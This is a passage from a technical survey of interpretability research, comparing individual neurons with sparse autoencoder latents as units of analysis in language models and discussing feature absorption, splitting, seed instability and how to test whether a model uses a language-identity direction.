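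Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered coarser concepts. For example, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, one would instead expect the smallest versions to put the most unrelated things together.

The essay also revisits the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several neurons for dogs. Researchers had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that nothing in the network uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature this way.

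A language model has far more to represent than an image classifier, so it could still need superposition where InceptionV1 does not. For language models, Cammarata's main explanation of apparent polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think them unrelated.

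Under superposition, the concepts best suited to share a neuron are those that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. In recursive generalization, each new concept is instead close to one the neuron already detects. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so a connection worked out afterwards is weak evidence of recursive generalization. Tracking what the neuron detects during training gives better evidence, and Cammarata reports that the pattern held in every case examined this way.

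### What the 90% figure measures

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In some smaller samples of strong activations, about 97% of the poles examined were not arbitrary mixtures.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects several changes. The models are newer and the tools are better, but the unit is also now a pole instead of a whole neuron, and a pole can pass even if it has several related meanings. Cammarata says the figure depends on what counts as one thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages do, and on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic also activates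 weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

Shabalin and Piotrowski separately tested the role of weak activations in the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They measured how easy it is to tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. When they used only each unit's strongest activations, neuron poles did about as well as the latents of transcoders, the sparse networks that imitate an MLP block. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the neurons did noticeably worse. So the claim that neurons are readable is much better supported for strong activations than for weak ones, and it is still unsettled how much the weak ones matter.

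### Removing the weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average.

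That is a small rise in loss for removing so much, but the result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed the test by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token went up.

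| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These results mean that a full account, in terms of neurons, of how a large model predicts one token would have hundreds of thousands of parts, and that the number grows as models do. They don't show that individual neurons are hard to read. For the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, the account would include an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs used fewer than 300 latents per token at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, although the researchers did not hold them to the same limit on lost accuracy.

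The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts but left the shared expert intact. Counting its neurons too, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, its neurons have few chances to fire on anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. This effect may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

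A small average rise in loss can also hide a large rise on rare text, because an activation that is weak on most web pages may matter a great deal for an unusual prompt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what text the Goodfire results are based on, and suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This gap is serious for safety because ordinary text often doesn't produce the behavior that people most want to anticipate.

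Earlier work suggested that weak activations can carry meaning. Anthropic designed an activation function called SoLU to make neurons easier to interpret, but it made the model perform worse until the researchers added a rescaling step after it. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, they came to suspect that this step helped partly because it let superposition back in through the smaller activations.

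### Can a written description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues looked at which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

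AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, since even a description that is too broad can pass. "American states" would probably do well for the Colorado neuron, because most random passages don't mention any state.

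Simulation is more demanding, because the judge has to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the neuron this reversed. On average, it recovered 73% of what was recoverable. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement recovered 0.08, the predictions would recover about 0.058. This shows that the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the model uses from a neuron, but only for strong activations. Finally, the agents wrote new text from the descriptions, and it made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

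*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also divides a neuron's activations into groups by meaning before describing them. The resulting explanations matched the neurons' activations much better than explanations written in a single pass. Dividing activations this way makes neurons easier to study, but it also complicates the claim that neurons are features. If a neuron's activations fall into three groups with different meanings, and later layers treat those groups differently, it is unclear why the neuron should count as one feature instead of three.

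### Circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE latents

The most direct way to compare neurons with SAE features is to count how many units it takes to explain a particular behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". They looked for a small circuit, a set of units that produces the right choice while every other unit stays at its average activation.

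Their score m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Faithfulness measures how much of this the circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means the model with every unit set to its average. If the whole model scores 4, "nothing" scores 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but sets the circuit's units to their averages and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the model then scores 0.4, completeness is 0.1. The ideal is 0, which would mean that no other part of the model can do the task.

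To choose the units, Arora and colleagues estimate how much each one contributes to m. They multiply the difference in its activation between the singular and plural sentences by the rate at which m changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to m, its contribution is about 0.45. The rate varies as the activation goes from 0.5 to 2.0, so the usual method averages it over several points. A newer method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for the given sentence.

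With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, matching the SAE circuits in size. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons went against neurons partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, where the neurons' output vectors have already been added together, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates, which fits the special role of the hidden space's axes.

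The 200-neuron result is consistent with Gemma 3 needing 286,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues explain one choice between two verb forms and leave everything else at its average, whereas the Gemma 3 test requires the model to predict all kinds of text almost as well as before. The neurons in a small circuit also aren't necessarily readable. To test whether they are, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

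Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for this question and hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of any other group except "state" also changed the top answer. Across 50 such questions, turning down a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

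Some neurons do not clearly match their group's name. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But using the model's own neurons leaves no reconstruction error and requires no extra training.

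### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

If neurons are the model's real units, a good learned dictionary should contain them. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this in 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared each latent's input direction with those of the neuron poles, and its output direction with the neurons' output vectors. They counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if its input and output cosines with the same neuron were both above 0.6 or 0.7. Random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so chance can't explain such matches.

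Neuron features made up a minority of the latents but fired more than ten times as often as the others. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they accounted for 58 to 83% of all latent activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features also seem to be the more reliable part of the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different random starts on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Even with a million latents, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and about half of those were neuron features. The layer itself has 20,480 neuron poles, not many fewer than the number of matched latents. They then compared how each transcoder and the real MLP block respond to small changes in their input. The alignment was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. It was still 0.3 using only the neuron features, but about 0.05 using only the other latents.

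Some of this may reflect the training method. In one type of transcoder, the latents that didn't match neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting points, but in another, most of the working ones moved a long way. Some of the latents that match no neuron also have clear meanings. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, the transcoder latent they selected fired on the phrase 76% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never did. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model did better, matching 20% of the phrases. In another test, when the model had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and the transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons into a clean representation of "red". It is uncertain whether the model itself uses that combination.

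The neuron view fits some of the curves well. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clear latents for position in a line each tracked a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching latents, and removing their contributions cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. A group of the model's own neurons can evidently cover a curve piece by piece, as SAE latents do.

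### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most of the evidence so far concerns what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. It would be a clear case of polysemanticity if judged only by its inputs. An automatically generated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

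Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a tool Anthropic developed to translate activation vectors from intermediate layers into concepts. The lens estimates how small changes to the vector affect what the model computes later, averaged over many token positions. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

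This is a different claim from Cammarata's 90%, and a neuron can pass one test and fail the other. A neuron that fires on ten unrelated kinds of text passes Shone and Dunlap's test if its output has one meaning. A neuron with unrelated concepts at its two poles also passes, because it can't add both at once. The test also depends on the J-lens, and Anthropic has since reported that noise from some token positions corrupts the average used to compute it.

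The purpose determines which test matters more. Looking at the output shows what a neuron contributes to an answer, but using the neuron to detect dangerous text requires knowing what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons both to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

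### What neurons leave unexplained in the residual stream

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

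Many directions in the residual stream may also be sums that no single neuron writes. In the invented model, the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8, 0). One neuron might fire on French articles and add (0.6, 0, 0), while another fires on accented letters and adds (0, 0.8, 0). Together they add the French direction, although neither output vector points along it. A list of what these two neurons detect would include articles and accented letters but not French. A defender of the single-neuron view can answer that if the model uses the sum, some later neuron probably has an input vector along that direction, and that neuron would be the feature for French. But attention heads and the final next-token scores also depend on the residual stream, so a direction can affect the output without any neuron reading it.

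Facts present a similar problem, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so the layers seem to share a set of meaningful directions. This sharing helps people interpret neurons, but it is a property of the residual stream that the meanings of individual neurons don't explain.

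The largest gap in this view is that it doesn't account for attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to break a line, neurons may supply the character count and act on the result, but attention heads compare the count with the line width by comparing directions in the residual stream.

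## The view that there is no single correct list of features

The other four views disagree about what features are, but each suggests that a model has a definite set of them. Supporters of the fifth view doubt this. They think researchers can divide what a model represents coarsely or finely, much as they could divide a country into regions or towns. The best division depends on the method and on what researchers want to explain, so no list of features is final.

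In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use the term "canonical" for the units of a final list of features. Such a list would be unique and complete, and its units would be atomic, meaning that they couldn't be broken down further. Most of the evidence against canonical units comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so it is often unclear whether that evidence counts against the idea of a final list or only against SAEs.

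### Is "dog" one feature or many?

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If a model represents both dogs and greyhounds, it might have two features, or one feature with variations. Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts that would settle such questions.

Training a larger SAE doesn't settle which list of features is correct. With enough latents, an SAE could assign a separate one to every activation vector in its training data. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly without explaining anything about them. Smith compares this to a Borges story about a man with perfect memory who gives every number its own name and can't see why that defeats the purpose of a number system.

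Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes, each with its own direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with six latents can represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square". An SAE with nine can have a latent for each combination of color and shape, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the vectors perfectly, so the reconstruction error can't show that the model has six features rather than nine.

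Smith also objects to defining a latent by the texts that activate it, because a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that marked a noun as singular or plural in a circuit for relative clauses. For many of these latents, the texts that produced the strongest activations suggested a more specific meaning. A model could also have internal variables, such as a counter for the steps of a computation, that don't correspond to anything in the text.

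### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq argues from an example that keeps more of the usual picture. Every feature in it is a single number that a dot product can read approximately. The example drops only the assumption that the activation vector is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value.

A model could represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace spanned by 50 directions for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal's direction would be a combination of these attribute directions. Some circuits could read the animal directions, for example to recall a fact about elephants, while others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal may cause allergies. Both the animal directions and the attribute directions would be features, because the model uses both.

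With only two attributes, size and furriness, their directions could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the direction for elephants could be (0.8, −0.6). The activation vector for an elephant can then be written as 1 × elephant or as 0.8 × size − 0.6 × furriness. If a list includes all three features at these values, they add up to (1.6, −1.2), which is twice the actual vector. Halving the values corrects the sum but gives "elephant" a value of 0.5, although a circuit that reads the elephant direction gets 1. The other 0.5 comes from size, which contributes 0.32, and furriness, which contributes 0.18.

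Leaving out either kind of feature also makes some circuits almost unreadable, though it keeps others simple. If a researcher describes the full-size model only in terms of animals, a circuit that uses size needs a connection to each of the 1,000 animals. If the researcher uses only attributes, a circuit that stores a fact about elephants needs 50 connections.

One objection is that "elephant" is only a bundle of attributes here, so the attributes are the real features. The model couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replies that the elephant direction is special because circuits read it, and that a description in smaller units would hide those circuits. The model can still represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" and "elephant" directions. Random directions in 50 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.14, positive or negative, so adding one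 direction doesn't change the reading along the other much.

The model is invented, and Bushnaq only guesses that real models are often like this, reasoning that separate circuits have little reason to share one set of directions. The invented model has a definite list of 1,050 features, but its activation vectors can't be written as a sum over that list, which is what an SAE looks for. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, which Bushnaq wrote with Bilal Chughtai, draws a related distinction between features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, and features of the model, which its computations use. Bushnaq suggests starting from the circuits instead, by breaking down the model's weights and seeing which directions each part reads and writes.

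### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is the best-known sign that the list of features an SAE finds depends on the SAE's size. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one that fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ASCII text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One SAE had two latents for tokens that start with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent clearly improved the probe, they counted it as part of the feature.

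This kind of splitting does little harm, since both latents are easy to identify and together they cover the letter. Some tasks need one "starts with L" latent and others need two. This example gives the fifth view its strongest support, because neither list is wrong.

### Why a "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short"

Feature absorption is harder to justify. Chanin and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the words' activation vectors and looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe.

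In one SAE at layer 3, a latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. It didn't fire on "short", even though a probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's choice of first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. On this word, the "short" latent was therefore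 supplying the "starts with S" direction that the main latent normally supplies.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is s + t, and the vector for any other S-word contains s but not t. Chanin and colleagues use a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption:

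| Latent | Reads along | Writes | Activation on "short" | Activation on other S-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | s − δt | s | 1 − δ | 1 |
| "short" | t | t + δs | 1 | 0 |

On "short", the reconstruction is (1 − δ)s + t + δs = s + t, which is exact for every δ. But the activations sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the general latent doesn't fire on "short". If every latent must write a direction of length 1, the sum still falls, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1.

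Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Absorption can also be partial. In a version where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both were present, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.

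They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token. The rate is probably an underestimate, since a case counts only if the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

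This is a practical problem for safety, because a latent that seems to track deception could fail to fire on particular kinds of deception, and its most strongly activating examples would not show the failure. But absorption is weak evidence against a correct list, because it occurs even in the toy model, where a correct list exists and the SAE fails to recover it.

### Moving latents from one SAE to another

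To find out what larger SAEs add, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the combined SAE is probably representing the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace similar ones rather than be added alongside them. They call this a reconstruction latent.

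"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they were sorted by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher.

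Leask and colleagues went step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the others in groups. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Some latents in the larger SAEs also resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents in large SAEs are combinations of simpler features by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on the model's activation vectors. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, Germany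 and words that start with a capital E.

A language model given only the descriptions of the meta-latents picked the correct original latent from five options 73% of the time, versus 20% by chance. Many of the meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown leaves out much of what distinguishes "Einstein". The meta-SAE was also trained to be sparse, like the first SAE, so its latents aren't necessarily atomic either. And a direction that overlaps with "scientist" and "Germany" could still be a feature in its own right, if circuits read it the way Bushnaq's circuits read "elephant". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing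 the one that suits the task.

### The same data with a different random start

SAEs of different sizes might learn different features just because some are too small or too large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the size, the data and the order of the data the same, and changed only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine. A latent counted as shared if pairing by reading direction and pairing by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

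Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia 160M and found that 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. They trained nine Pythia SAEs in total, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents without a match were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The nearest latent in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer, often foreign words, and the cosine similarity between the two latents was about 0.1. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might never have learned of the latent for country names.

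Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide up the activation space, not as the list of features the model uses. They note that SAE training has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. Different seeds might therefore give different lists because several lists are equally good, or because training fails to find the best one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent came back. They required only that another SAE have a latent whose writing direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original. By this looser standard, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type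 of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several sparsity levels at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the share of unstable TopK latents, but it had levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

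The unstable latents contribute less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still did more damage to both. The unstable latents also tend to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

The directions of the unstable latents lie mostly in a smaller part of the activation space, so they are not random. The part found in one run also fits the unstable latents of other runs well. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. Different SAEs find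 the same plane but divide it differently, as they can with a curve. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way.

### Can better training restore a unique list?

The main reply to this view is that the failures come from particular training methods. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to prevent absorption. Their SAE contains nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

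loss = |x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + … + |x − x̂ₙ|²

Here x̂₁ uses only the smallest group and x̂ₙ uses every latent. (An extra term helps to revive latents that have stopped firing.)

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not. On "short", the smallest group reconstructs (1 − δ)s, while the true vector is s + t, so the squared error is 1 + δ². Full absorption doubles this error from 1 to 2. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.2, the best δ is 0.1 instead of 1, so the "starts with S" latent keeps firing. The grouping limits absorption only if some group contains the general latent ("starts with S") without the specific one ("short"). Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed group sizes and sizes drawn at random during training. Random sizes can eventually separate any two latents.

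In a toy model with a known hierarchy of features, the nested SAE recovered the general features and a standard one didn't. Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in standard SAEs trained on a small model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000, the latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2, nested SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones and did better at detecting and removing concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

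A nested SAE can list both "dog" and "greyhound", which makes Smith's question less pressing. But the researcher still chooses the group sizes, or the rule for sampling them, which influences how general the first latents are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across runs or sparsity levels.

Another approach is to make agreement between runs a goal in itself, as the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) recommends. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a standard SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. A reproducible list can therefore reconstruct the activations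 almost as well as a standard one. It could still be wrong, because all runs share the same sparsity penalty and could leave the same gap at "short".

Theorems offer the strongest support for a unique list, but they assume that one exists. Liu's theorem, for example, applies only to functions that are sums of responses to separate directions. Liu's algorithm chooses its inputs, and the number it has to try grows only polynomially with the number of features and dimensions. But Liu cites evidence that related problems are computationally hard for methods that observe random examples. An SAE can't choose its inputs either, and has to work with whatever activation vectors the text produces.

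Liu's theorem is compatible with Bushnaq's argument. If each circuit in the animal model responded nonlinearly to one direction, and the responses were just added together, the algorithm could in principle find all 1,050 directions. It would find them from what the model computes with its activation vectors, without having to write those vectors as a sum of features.

### Features can be real without a unique list

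The claim that there is no unique list is weaker than the claim that there are no features. The model may use the distinction between base64 and other text, and also the distinction between letters and digits within base64. Whether it does so doesn't depend on how coarse or fine a list we choose. Chanin and colleagues used a probe and an intervention to show that the "starts with S" direction affects how the model spells "short", despite the gap in the SAE's list.

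Smith accepts the weak claim, but wrote in a later review that the essay should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong". Smith still considered SAEs useful for exploring a model, but objected to treating their latents as the model's true variables.

Even if no single list of features is correct, some lists can be better than others for a given purpose. For finding words that start with S, a latent that misses "short" is worse than one that doesn't. But the view does undermine the plan to make a model safe by checking all its features, because what counts as "all" depends on how finely someone chooses to divide them. A latent for chemistry might pass such a check even though a larger SAE would split it into several latents, including one for nerve agents.

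## Does the model use the direction? The case of language identity

Each proposed direction needs its own evidence, however finely one divides a model's features. Language identity is convenient to test because labels are easy to get, translations supply pairs of texts with the same content, and a simple program can check which language a model writes. Researchers can almost always read the language of a text from a model's activation vectors, but it is harder to show that the model uses the direction they read it from.

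### What a direction has to pass

Suppose someone proposes a direction for French. Each of these tests rules out a different mistake:

| Test | Expected result | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | When the reading is high, the text is French | The direction stands for something broader, such as Romance languages |
| Sensitivity | When the text is French, the reading is high | The direction stands for something narrower, such as French verbs |
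| New text | Both results hold for text from other sources | The direction reflects the original examples, such as parliamentary debates |
| Baselines | The direction does better than a random direction, a single neuron or a count of common words | The result is trivial |
| Adding | The model writes French and still answers the question | The direction goes along with French but has no effect on the output |
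| Removing | Predictions get worse for French text only | The direction works when a researcher pushes on it, but the model doesn't normally rely on it |

Tests of specificity and sensitivity, tests on new text, and comparisons with baselines check decoding, meaning whether the direction carries information about French. Adding or removing the direction tests whether the model uses that information. Neither intervention alone is enough to show use. Adding a large amount of the direction may produce French through a mechanism the model rarely uses otherwise, and a model that loses one direction may compensate with another.

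Specificity is a strict test for rare concepts. In the training text of the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, only 0.13% of tokens were in Arabic script. A latent that fired on every Arabic-script token and on 1% of other tokens would be 99.5% accurate on a balanced test set. But in ordinary text, about 12% of the tokens it fired on would be in Arabic script.

The result also depends on the negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the search for a direction that represents politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, a direction for people in general will look like a direction for politicians. If they are the names of other people, a direction for anything political will look like one too. Similarly, a French direction tested only against English might represent "not English".

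### Four things that "language" can mean

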